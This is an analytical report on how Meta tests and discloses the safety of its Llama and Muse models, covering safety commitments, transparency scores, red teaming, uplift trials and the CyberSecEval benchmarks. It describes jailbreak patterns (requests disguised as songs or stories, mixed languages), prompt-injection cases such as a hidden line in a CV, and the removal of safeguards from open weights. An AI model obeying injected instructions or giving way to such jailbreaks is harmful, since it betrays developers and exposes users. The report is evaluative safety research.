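The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Meta and 15 other companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more demanding than the White House commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below them. The companies also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Meta published its own that month.

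The Seoul commitments added a date and a consequence for a bad result, both missing from the White House text. The companies would still choose their own thresholds, judge for themselves whether a model had crossed one, and take account of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Like the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments carried no penalty for breaking them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines. Some now make pausing conditional on what competitors do. This is understandable for a company that expects its rivals to continue, but it makes the pledge weakest under intense competition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the finding as a sign that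 the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative.

### Meta's own account, and a score out of 30

Meta says it has acted on the White House commitments. It published a statement about them in 2023, and a year later it was one of six original signatories that described their progress to *MIT Technology Review*. Wang and colleagues found some of the companies' claims unconvincing. For example, Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only information a company shared beyond what it published. Meta also wrote that it intended to detect insider threats, but gave no evidence that it had started.

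Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories by dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each based on an excerpt from the White House text. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed about 76% of the time and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

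Meta scored 20 out of 30 (67%), tying with Amazon for fifth place behind OpenAI (83%), Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The average was 53%.

| Commitment | Meta's points | Where it lost points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red teaming | 2 of 3 | No evidence of tests for self-replication or tool use |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | No private channel to government about its models |
| Weight security | 0 of 3 | No evidence of any of the three practices |
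| Reporting of flaws | 1 of 2 | No bounty specifically for AI |
| Labelling of AI content | 4 of 4 | None |
| Public reports | 5 of 7 | No results of adversarial testing; nothing on fairness and bias |
| Societal risk research | 3 of 4 | No evidence of giving its trust and safety team enough authority |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | No lasting programme to explain AI to the public |

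Meta's total score slightly overstates how well it did on testing. On the five commitments that concern testing, security and reporting, Meta earned 11 of 19 points. Anthropic earned 18, OpenAI 16, Google and Microsoft 13 each, and Amazon 12. Meta was last among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, but ahead of the other ten signatories.

Yes-or-no scoring also doesn't show how much a company did. Meta got its point for external red teaming because it worked with outside experts and took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event where volunteers tried to make several companies' models fail. That is real outside testing, but it is much less than giving an independent team months of access and the right to publish.

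These scores measure disclosure, not safety. A company would get no point for an excellent programme against insider threats if it kept the programme secret, but could get full marks for a well-written policy that its staff ignored. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports. For the other seven, a missing point means Meta's compliance is unproven.

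The missing results of adversarial testing are more serious, because Meta had promised to publish them. The model card for Llama 3.3, the model that Wang and colleagues assessed, described how Meta had tested it but not what the testers found. Meta has a partial defence. Its paper on the Llama 3 models had covered its red teaming at greater length. Llama 3.3 was also a smaller model that Meta presented as roughly matching Llama 3.1 405B, so it is debatable whether the commitment covered it.

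### Two broader indexes

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data to the handling of misuse. Meta completed a report on Llama 4 for the researchers, who then scored it and gave the company a chance to respond. Two of the researchers had also worked on the White House scoring, so the two assessments are not entirely independent.

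Meta's total score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31, while the average fell from 58 to about 41 (Stanford University, 2025). The questions had become harder, and more than half were new, with only nine unchanged. But Amazon lost only 2 points and Anthropic 5 under the same revision, so the harder questions probably explain only part of Meta's 29-point drop. Among the six companies the index has covered since 2023, Meta went from first to last.

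The category scores are more useful than the total for judging Meta's testing. Llama 4 earned one of five points for disclosure about risks and none of five for safeguards. Meta did not reveal which outside parties, if any, it had hired to evaluate the model's risks.

This result also weakens the claim that open weights provide transparency. Anyone could download Llama 4 and experiment with it, but they could not learn from Meta how well its safeguards had worked in testing. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses and does not publish its flagship model's weights, scored 72.

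The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, assesses more than disclosure. Its summer 2026 index compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades, weighting the indicators within each area as they thought best. The institute then averaged the grades.

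Meta received a D+ in the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, scoring 1.32 on a scale where an A is 4.0. It came fourth, well behind Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). Its grade has improved slowly, from an F (0.65) in the first index (Tom's Guide, *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*) to a D (1.10) in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* and now a D+. Meta's best grade in the latest edition was a C- for its safety framework, and its worst was an F for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It got a D+ for risk assessment, the area closest to this report's subject.

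The index reflects a point of view. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, but a company can disagree with that and still test its products carefully. Meta got a D- for current harms. That grade draws partly on models' performance on safety benchmarks, so it depends less than the other grades on what companies choose to publish. The institute relies mainly on public documents and assumes that companies' official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

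Some of the institute's observations are more informative than its grades. Meta's bug bounties now cover catastrophic risks, which is broader coverage than Wang and colleagues found in 2024. But the institute reports that Meta's reasonable written policy on whistleblowing is "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement", a contract that bars a person from criticizing the company. When a company tests its own models, its employees may be the only people who know that a test went badly or never took place. If they expect to be punished for speaking up, the public loses one of the few checks on in-house testing.

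### Weight security at a company that publishes weights

Meta's zero for weight security, apparently its worst failure, is partly a result of how Wang and colleagues scored the commitment. Most companies did badly on it. The average was 17% if Palantir gets nothing, as in the paper's text, or 23% if Palantir gets full marks, as in the paper's table of scores.

The commitment covers only unreleased weights, but Wang and colleagues scored Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone could download. They gave full marks for labelling images and audio to companies whose main models produce neither. If they had treated Meta the same way on weight security, its total would have risen to 23 out of 30, equal to Google's.

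That would have been too generous, however, because every open model starts out unreleased. In the weeks before a launch, Meta may have versions that it has not yet trained to refuse dangerous requests. It may also decide after testing not to release the model, but that decision has little effect if someone has already copied the weights. In early 2023, Meta offered the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were circulating online.

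Wan and colleagues think companies can publish the detail they ask for about security practices with little if any risk of helping attackers, though Meta could argue otherwise. Eight of the 13 companies they assessed provided that detail, including Anthropic and Google, which have cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Meta did not provide it. The Future of Life Institute does not try to grade how well companies protect their weights, because they so rarely disclose enough to judge.

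The commitment matters more to Meta now that its most capable models are closed. A thief who copied Muse Wonder Full could run it without Meta's filters or account bans.

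## Red teaming and human trials of the Llama models

Disclosure indexes record whether Meta reported a test but reveal little about the test's quality. Meta's own papers on the Llama models give more detail. Meta assembled a large red team for Llama 2 in 2023 and ran a controlled trial with human participants for Llama 3 in 2024. For Llama 4, in 2025, it published a model card with almost no safety results. Current models are far more capable than any of these, so the results are now useful mainly as evidence of how Meta tests and reports.

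### Llama 2 and its 350 red teamers

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, over 350 employees, contract workers and outside vendors tried to make Llama 2 produce harmful output. Some specialized in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights.

Meta gave the testers definitions of the risk categories and a few examples of risky exchanges. Each tester then joined a subteam that focused on one kind of harm, such as human trafficking, or one style of attack, such as hypothetical questions. After each conversation, the tester labelled the type of risk and rated its severity on a five-point scale. Testers sometimes wrote in other languages, but they were looking for harmful answers in English.

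Early versions of the model often refused a direct request but gave the same material in a song or story. Some warned that the content was inappropriate and then supplied it anyway. Meta used the testers' conversations to retrain the model, gave the testers the new version to attack, and repeated this over several months.

Meta measured progress by counting how many prompts per tester per hour produced an answer that broke Meta's rules. On the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, or from about one every 33 minutes to one every 2 hours and 13 minutes. Meta also retested each new version with the prompts that had worked before, and on average 90% of them no longer worked.

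The hourly rate is a sensible measure in one respect, because safeguards are supposed to make misuse take more effort. But it depends on both the number of prompts a tester tries in an hour and the share that succeed. If testers try 20 prompts an hour throughout, the success rate falls from 9% to about 2%. If they write longer conversations in the later rounds and try only 10 an hour, the same final hourly rate means a success rate of 4.5%, so the success rate has fallen by a factor of two instead of four. Meta did not publish the number of attempts.

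The testers may also have changed between rounds, and a fresh team might find weaknesses that a tired one, repeating old ideas, might miss. Meta had trained the model on earlier attacks, so some of the improvement may apply only to those attacks.

Even a perfectly measured rate would leave out severity, because it counts medical advice without a disclaimer the same as instructions for a bomb. It also measures how readily the model gives harmful answers, not whether those answers would help a criminal. Someone planning a serious crime can easily spare two hours, and once one person finds a prompt that works, others can copy it. The rate is therefore better for comparing successive versions of a model than for deciding whether any of them is safe to release.

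Meta also had human raters judge the answers that Llama 2 and several competitors gave to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided whether it was a violation. Llama 2's violation rates were similar to or lower than its competitors'. Meta warned that the choice of prompts and the raters' subjectivity affected these results. Meta had also written the rules the raters applied and had trained Llama 2, but not its competitors, to follow them.

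The weapons tests mattered most for the release decision. Meta tested whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but its paper reports only that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". It doesn't explain what the testers asked or what Meta considered marginal. The conclusion was probably right, because Llama 2 was much weaker than GPT-4, but readers couldn't check it from the paper.

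### The chemical and biological weapons trial

Meta tested this risk much more rigorously for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an uplift study that tested whether the model could help people plan a chemical or biological attack.

Meta recruited participants for their scientific or operational experience, and they worked in teams of two. Low-skill teams had no formal training, while moderate-skill teams had some formal training and practical experience. Each team had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, covering how to acquire, produce, weaponize and deliver an agent.

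The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams had the internet and Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and draw on a preloaded collection of hundreds of scientific papers. For its time, this was a good setup for drawing out what the model could do.

Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning graded each plan at all four stages on its scientific accuracy, its detail, how well it avoided detection and how likely it was to succeed. To reduce individual bias, they used a Delphi process, in which experts typically score separately, see each other's judgements and then revise their own. Meta combined the scores into one total for each plan.

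The teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly better than the control teams. Meta found the same result for both its 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, and for both chemical and biological attacks. After discussing the results with experts, Meta judged that releasing Llama 3 carried a "low risk" of increasing the danger of such attacks.

How reassuring this result is depends on the size of the study. Meta did not publish the number of teams, so a calculation has to start from invented figures. Suppose the experts graded plans from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 15 points between similar teams, and that there were 15 teams in each group. At the usual 5% significance level, the smallest true difference that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

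2.8 × 15 × √(2/15) ≈ 15 points.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the significance level, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% chance of detection. Larger studies can detect smaller effects, but the improvement is slow:

| Teams in each group | People in total | Smallest gain a study would usually detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 60 | 15 points |
| 25 | 100 | 12 points |
| 50 | 200 | 8 points |
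| 100 | 400 | 6 points |

A study with 15 teams in each group would detect a true gain of 7.5 points only about a quarter of the time, so it would most likely report no significant uplift even though such a gain could matter a great deal. Suppose the average unaided plan scores 40, and only a plan scoring over 70 has a real chance of working. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of unaided plans pass that mark. Adding 7.5 points to every score raises the share to 6.7%, which nearly triples the number of dangerous plans.

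Meta's trial may have been large enough to rule this out. The paper says that a preliminary study included a "robust power analysis" to make sure the sample was big enough. But the sample size needed depends on the size of the effect to be detected, which the paper doesn't give. It also omits the average scores and the margin of error. A likely range of minus 4 to plus 5 points for the model's effect would be strong evidence of low risk, while a range of minus 10 to plus 20 would show very little.

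Disclosing the number of teams would not help anyone build a weapon, so secrecy about weapons doesn't explain these omissions. In the same paper, Meta reported that 62 volunteers took part in its uplift study on hacking. The separate results for each model and type of weapon add less reassurance than they seem to, because each comparison involves fewer teams. Halving the number of teams makes the smallest gain the study could detect about 40% larger.

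Other features of the trial limit what it can show. Real attackers could spend months on a plan and would have to carry it out, so they might need help with failed experiments that a written exercise doesn't include. The trial did not cover highly trained scientists. The paper also doesn't mention whether the graders knew which teams had used Llama 3, or whether the teams' version refused dangerous requests, which would have hidden some of the model's ability.

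This is still the best safety experiment that Meta published on a Llama model. It had a control group, realistic tools and expert graders, and it measured what people could do with the model instead of what the model would say. Meta's conclusion may well have been right. The main problem is that Meta reported too little for others to judge how much risk the trial ruled out.

Meta's other safety results for Llama 3 are also hard to check. Its red team found that long conversations produced more harmful answers than single questions, and that mixing languages in one prompt could weaken the model's safeguards. But the paper doesn't give an hourly rate to compare with Llama 2's. It uses Meta's internal benchmarks to compare how often Llama 3 and its competitors gave harmful answers. Meta acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce these numbers, so it left the competitors unnamed.

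### What the Llama 4 model card left out

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. The model card, which Red Hat reproduces in its copy of Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct*, lists three "critical" risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons; child safety; and cyberattacks.

On weapons, the card says that Meta used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" and did additional red teaming, but it gives no results or general conclusion. It also doesn't say whether Meta repeated the Llama 3 trial, although Meta named uplift studies as a possible method in its safety framework that year. On child safety, the card says that experts assessed the model and that Meta used their findings for further training, but it again gives no results.

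The Llama 4 model card gives a conclusion only in its section on cyberattacks. Meta identified the abilities an attacker would need, tested Llama 4 and similar models for them, and found that Llama 4 did not add risk "plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". The card doesn't include the test scores.

Meta disclosed much more about what the model did well. The same card has scores on 14 benchmarks of subjects such as mathematics, coding and image understanding. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the blog post announcing the release, also gives figures for political balance, reporting that Llama 4 refused under 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Refusing fewer political questions makes a product more attractive. Meta could also have published at least the broad results of its weapons tests.

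The announcement also introduced Generative Offensive Agent Testing (GOAT), an automated system that imitates a moderately skilled attacker over a long conversation. Meta said GOAT let human red teamers concentrate on newer kinds of attack. This sounds like an improvement on the Llama 2 process, but Meta did not report how often GOAT succeeded against Llama 4.

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, explains why Llama 4 lost points on risk. Meta got credit for listing the risks it had considered. For results, Meta described its internal process, in which reviewers assess the remaining risk and a leadership team approves the release. The graders gave this no points because it did not disclose what Meta had found.

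Journalists and safety researchers also criticized the card. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, judged it about as brief and limited in detail as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixty British lawmakers had just accused Google, in a letter, of breaking its Seoul commitments over that model. Meta had signed the same commitments, though the letter was not about Meta.

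Meta could have said how many people took part, whether there was a control group and who designed the tests, even though there are reasonable defences of a short model card. Detailed results on weapons can help attackers see where a model is useful, and Llama 4 was behind the best models of its time. Meta published less detailed evidence for Llama 4 than for Llama 3, although the new model was more capable.

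### The leaderboard dispute

Most public criticism of Llama 4 concerned its performance claims. In the announcement, Meta cited a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two models it released, on LMArena, the leaderboard also known as Chatbot Arena. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, that put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that was different from the model people could download.

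On 8 April, LMArena's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They changed their rules and published over 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests. In these, the model consistently gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

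Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was optimized for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. A Meta executive also denied that the company had manipulated benchmark scores, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*.

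The score was genuine, and Meta disclosed that it came from an experimental version. But Meta used it to advertise Maverick's value for money, which was misleading because customers could not get the version that received the score.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun was leaving to found an AI company and was openly critical of Meta, so his account may not be impartial. But it fits what LMArena had already shown for one benchmark, and LeCun was one of Meta's most senior scientists.

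LeCun also said that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. If so, Zuckerberg may not have known what the team had done. This matters for safety because the leaders who approve a release rely on their staff's results. If employees present those results too favourably, they mislead these leaders as well as the public.

None of this shows that Meta manipulated a safety test, but a company that reports its own safety results could do something similar. It could measure refusals on a cautious version of a model and helpfulness on a more permissive one, then publish both figures under one name. Outsiders caught the LMArena problem within days because they could compare the public model with the one on the leaderboard. They could not check Llama 4's weapons tests this way because Meta had not published any scores.

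### The model Meta tests and the model people can make

When a model's weights are open, a determined user can modify it after testing, so the results of even an honest and complete test may not apply to the version that person ends up with. Outside researchers have found that inexpensive further training can remove a model's safety training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open models, argues that current governance frameworks are not equipped to deal with the resulting risks.

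Meta released Llama 2 as a chat model and as a base model that had not yet been through safety training, so some users had no safety training to remove. On ToxiGen, a benchmark for hateful text, the largest base model gave toxic answers 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the chat model. Meta advised people who used the base model to take extra precautions, but someone who wanted toxic text could ignore the advice.

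The same problem affects safeguards outside the model. Meta offers a separate filter, Llama Guard, which checks users' requests and the model's answers. In Meta's tests, it reduced Llama 3's violations by 65% on average. For Llama 4, Meta tested common uses with the filter switched on. That is a fair test of a responsible company's chatbot, but it doesn't cover a criminal running the model at home, who would leave the filter off.

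Tests of refusals are still useful for open models because most people never alter a model, and a business that builds a customer service assistant needs to know how it will behave. But Llama 2's fall from 1.8 to 0.45 successful prompts an hour is almost no guide to what a criminal could do with an altered copy. If refusals did not hold the teams back, the Llama 3 trial is more relevant because it measured the quality of people's plans.

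Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, Meta did not report testing a deliberately altered copy of Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 4. Even such a test would cover only the methods available at release. Someone using Llama 3 today can combine it with better software than Meta's participants had in 2024. A developer of open models therefore needs to leave a margin for later improvements.

Not every open model can be made dangerous. Removing refusals exposes knowledge a model already has, but adding missing knowledge requires suitable data and expertise. If a model performs very poorly in a well-designed test without safeguards, an altered copy will probably not be much use to an attacker either. Good evidence of low ability is therefore more likely to hold after a model is altered than evidence of good behaviour.

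Meta published more of this evidence in August 2026 for Muse Glimmer, its small open model. The model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, compares Glimmer with three other companies' models on six benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge and laboratory skills. Kimi K3, a larger open model from China, scored higher than Glimmer on all six. Meta concluded that Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats", partly because people could already download a more capable model.

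That argument is reasonable for attackers who can run a large model. Those limited to a home computer would choose among smaller ones. Glimmer beat both similarly sized models on two of the six tests, one of biological knowledge and one of laboratory protocols. The differences were small, so its advantage probably adds little risk. But the card doesn't mention testing a copy with its refusals removed or with extra scientific training.

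Meta did not measure Glimmer's cyber and loss-of-control risks separately. It inferred that they were moderate or lower because Muse Spark, a generally stronger model, had received that rating. The inference is sound if the rating reflected what Muse Spark could do without safeguards. If the rating depended on filters or account bans, it would not carry over to a model that people run on their own computers.

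## CyberSecEval, Meta's published cybersecurity tests

Meta has published many of its cybersecurity tests as well as the results. CyberSecEval is a series of test suites that anyone can download and run on a language model. The first version appeared in December 2023 as part of Purple Llama, Meta's collection of open safety tools, which also includes the Llama Guard filter. The fourth followed in 2025. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of tests that ask models for malicious code, describes the series as the longest-running cybersecurity benchmark suite for language models.

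Outsiders could rerun most of CyberSecEval, unlike the weapons tests on Llama 4, and a team at Google got very different results from Meta's.

### Insecure code and requests for help with attacks

The first version of CyberSecEval tests whether a model suggests code with security weaknesses when it helps programmers, and whether it helps someone attack a computer system.

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) built the coding tests in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* from real software. They wrote 189 rules that search code for insecure practices, such as copying text into memory without checking that it fits. They ran these rules over open-source programs and turned each match into a test. The model either continues the code from the ten lines before the insecure one or answers a plain-English request for code that does the same job. It passes if none of the rules match its answer.

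Seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families wrote insecure code in 30% of the tests on average. The models that were better at coding wrote insecure code more often. Bhatt and colleagues suspected that models good at learning patterns from their training data also learn the insecure ones.

The grading probably undercounted insecure answers. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 96% of the answers the rules had flagged were insecure, but the rules had caught only 79% of the insecure ones. If those rates hold across the whole test, the true share of insecure answers is about 36% (30% × 0.96 ÷ 0.79).

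For the second risk, security specialists wrote sentence fragments, combined them into requests and used a Llama model to vary the wording. This gave them 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten attack tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods. A text search picks out refusals, and two Llama models then judge whether the remaining answers would help an attacker. On average, the tested models helped with just over half of the requests.

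This test measures willingness more than ability, because Meta did not check whether the answers would produce a working attack. Some requests were ambiguous because network administrators also scan their own networks for weak points. The automatic grading mostly matched Meta's hand checks, but *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* notes that Meta did not report how often human checkers agreed with one another, and experts may well disagree about what counts as help.

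Outside researchers concentrated on the coding tests. *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, by Hariharan, Majid and colleagues, found that many code samples contained comments mentioning the insecure practice, which nudged models towards repeating it. Removing the comments raised models' scores by 12.2% to 22.2%. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), at Columbia University, judged the tests' specifications "unclear and impractical". The 30% figure is only a rough guide, because the comments lowered models' scores and the missed flaws raised them.

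### Prompt injection and small programs to break into

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) kept the old tests and added several new ones, including tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips a model instructions that conflict with those of the application's developer. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model to recommend them.

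Each test gives the model a developer's instruction, such as to keep a password secret, and an attacker's message meant to extract it. A second model grades the reply by answering a simple question, such as whether it contains the password. The tests cover 15 attack techniques, including writing in another language and inventing a scenario in which the rule does not apply.

Meta's figures for these tests conflict. The abstract of *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) gives the attacks' success rate as 26% to 41%, depending on the model. The paper's conclusion gives it as 13% to 47%, but the introduction reports that range for a different test. Meta's web summary of the paper gives 25% to 50%. Even at the lowest of these rates, developers could not rely on a model to keep to its instructions.

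Another test covers code interpreters, which let a model run the code it writes. Meta wrote 500 prompts asking models to misuse an interpreter, for instance by breaking out of the closed environment where the code runs. Models complied with 35% of them on average.

Meta also improved its tests by starting to measure false refusals, using innocent requests that sound suspicious. A model can get a perfect score on attack requests by refusing every question about security, but it would then be useless to the people who defend networks. Several models refused fewer than 15% of the innocent requests, but one version of Code Llama refused 70%.

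The exploitation tests are the most directly relevant to dangerous ability. A generator produces small programs, about 100 lines long, each with a security flaw, and the model has to find an input that exploits it. In a buffer overflow test, the program reserves a fixed space in memory for some text, and any text longer than that overwrites the memory next to it. The model gets half a point for changing the value stored there and a full point for changing it to the right number.

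The basic design of these tests is good. Most of the programs are new, so a model can't have memorized their answers, and running the program shows whether an answer works. Most models scored zero on buffer overflows. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that current models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense".

### Google's retest

Two months later, two researchers at Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws in software, challenged the basis for that conclusion (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). Meta's prompt showed the model a whole program and asked for only the answer. The model could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss, all of which human experts do.

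Their system, Project Naptime, gave models a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter for calculations and a debugger, which shows what a program does with a particular input. A model could try something, look at the result and try again, for up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand also allowed up to 20 fresh attempts at each problem. The best score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00 on buffer overflows, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder set of memory corruption tests, in which the model must crash the program.

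The scores for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the four models on most of these tests, help separate the effect of the tools from the effect of repeated attempts.

| Test | Meta's prompt, one attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
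| Memory corruption, corrected | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, the tools raised scores more than extra attempts did. One attempt with tools scored higher than 20 without, and the attempts without tools earned only half points. On the memory corruption tests, the tools hardly helped on a single attempt but helped a lot over 20.

Part of the rise in memory corruption scores came from changes to the test. Glazunov and Brand added software that detects memory errors more reliably, which by itself doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32. They also found that models could crash some of Meta's programs with a single unexpected character, a much easier solution than Meta had intended. The last row of the table shows the scores after they removed this shortcut. Google competes with Meta and had a reason to make its own system look good, but the two researchers published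 the correction, which lowered their best result.

Better tools did not help every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 on buffer overflows with Naptime and 0.19 without it, over 20 attempts each. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime, and up to 0.72 when the researchers added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

Weak elicitation therefore partly explains Meta's low scores. Attackers can use debuggers, try 20 times and reword a prompt, so the higher scores are the relevant ones for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Even those may be too low, because Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the uncorrected memory corruption tests rose from 0.60 to 0.76 when Glazunov and Brand doubled the number of steps.

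Meta's practical conclusion was sounder than its evidence. Glazunov and Brand also thought models needed "substantial progress" before they could meaningfully help professional security researchers, because finding a flaw in a large real program is much harder than breaking a small one known to have a flaw.

In its next paper, in July 2024, Meta acknowledged that Naptime had improved results by up to 20 times and planned to explore such methods later, but it still tested Llama 3 on these problems with a single direct prompt. Llama 3 405B scored about 22% higher than GPT-4 Turbo, and Meta concluded that it had no breakthrough ability. Meta had only a month to rebuild the test, but it was about to release the model's weights and could not take them back.

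### Phishing and autonomous attacks

That July paper was *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which Meta published with Llama 3.1. It added tests of how much the model could help with phishing, hacking by people, and hacking with no human involvement.

Spear phishing means deceiving a particular person with messages written for them. In Meta's simulation, one model invents a victim with a job and interests, and another plays that victim in a conversation. The model under test tries to persuade the victim to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment. A judge model graded 250 conversations for each model tested. Four people also graded ten conversations for each, without knowing which model had written them.

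On a five-point scale, the human graders gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. The judge model's grades closely tracked theirs. With so few human grades, the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 405B could easily be due to chance. The bigger weakness, which Meta acknowledged, is that a model playing a victim may not react as a person would.

Meta used a "helpful-only" version of Llama 3 for this test, so refusals were less likely to hide the model's ability. This version is closer than the ordinary chat model to what a criminal could make from the open weights, but Meta did not train it further to make it a better attacker.

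To test autonomous hacking, Meta connected each model to a computer with standard hacking tools and told it to attack a Windows server. Over 100 rounds, the model chose a command, saw the output and chose the next. Meta also gave it five leaked passwords, one of which worked. Judge models compared the records of these attacks with a list of steps that real ransomware gangs take.

Meta ran 85 of these attacks, 43 with Llama models and the rest with GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2. Llama was good at finding the services running on the server, but every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. No model completed a step that Meta rated high-risk, and Meta judged the risk of autonomous attacks with Llama 3 low.

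That was probably right for the models as tested. But Meta used one simple agent without prompting techniques for planning or reasoning, which was a serious limitation after Naptime. Meta warned that skilled attackers who put in more work might do better.

### The hacking trial with 62 employees

The most informative part of CyberSecEval 3 is an uplift study of how much Llama 3 405B helped people hack. Of the 141 Meta employees who volunteered, 62 completed it. Of these, 31 had experience in offensive security, such as professional work breaking into systems with the owner's permission, and the other 31 had technical backgrounds but were new to hacking.

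Each participant spent an hour trying to break into a practice computer using a search engine, then an hour on a second computer using both a search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama 3. Both computers were among the easier ones on Hack The Box, a hacking practice site. Half of each group attacked them in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty would not distort the result.

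Meta divided each attack into four phases: finding the services running on the computer, identifying a possible way in, getting in, and taking full control. Participants timed themselves, and the study's leader corrected their reports using records of the commands they had typed.

| | Novices | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 31 | 31 |
| Phases completed with Llama 3 | 22% more (39, up from 32) | 6% fewer |
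| Average time per comparable phase | 9 min 12 s less | 1 min 44 s less |
| p-value for the difference in completing phases | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Neither difference in completion was statistically significant. A p-value of 0.34 means that if Llama 3 made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. No novice completed all four phases, with or without the model. Most novices (22 of 31) felt they learned faster with it, but the survey's only statistically significant result was that they found the work less mentally demanding.

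The trial was too small to show that Llama 3 was harmless. If the completed phases were independent events, which is only roughly true, counts of 39 and 32 would be consistent with the model causing novices to complete anywhere from about 24% fewer phases in an hour to about 95% more.

Another problem is that everyone used Llama 3 in the second hour. Practice from the first hour would make the model look more helpful than it was, and tiredness would make it look less helpful. Meta also said some participants may have felt rushed because they had meetings afterwards. Letting half of each group use the model first would have made it much easier to separate these effects from the model's.

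The paper's main text describes the uplift as "negligible", but its appendix correctly states that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the novices' gain came from the model, chance or bias. The appendix also lists ten limitations, including a sample smaller than Meta wanted, the low difficulty of hacking the computers and an outage that forced seven experts to finish on a later day.

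Meta reported this trial in far more detail than its chemical and biological weapons trial on the same model. It disclosed the number of participants, the p-values and the instructions, so readers can see that the result rules out little.

### Version 4 and the turn to defence

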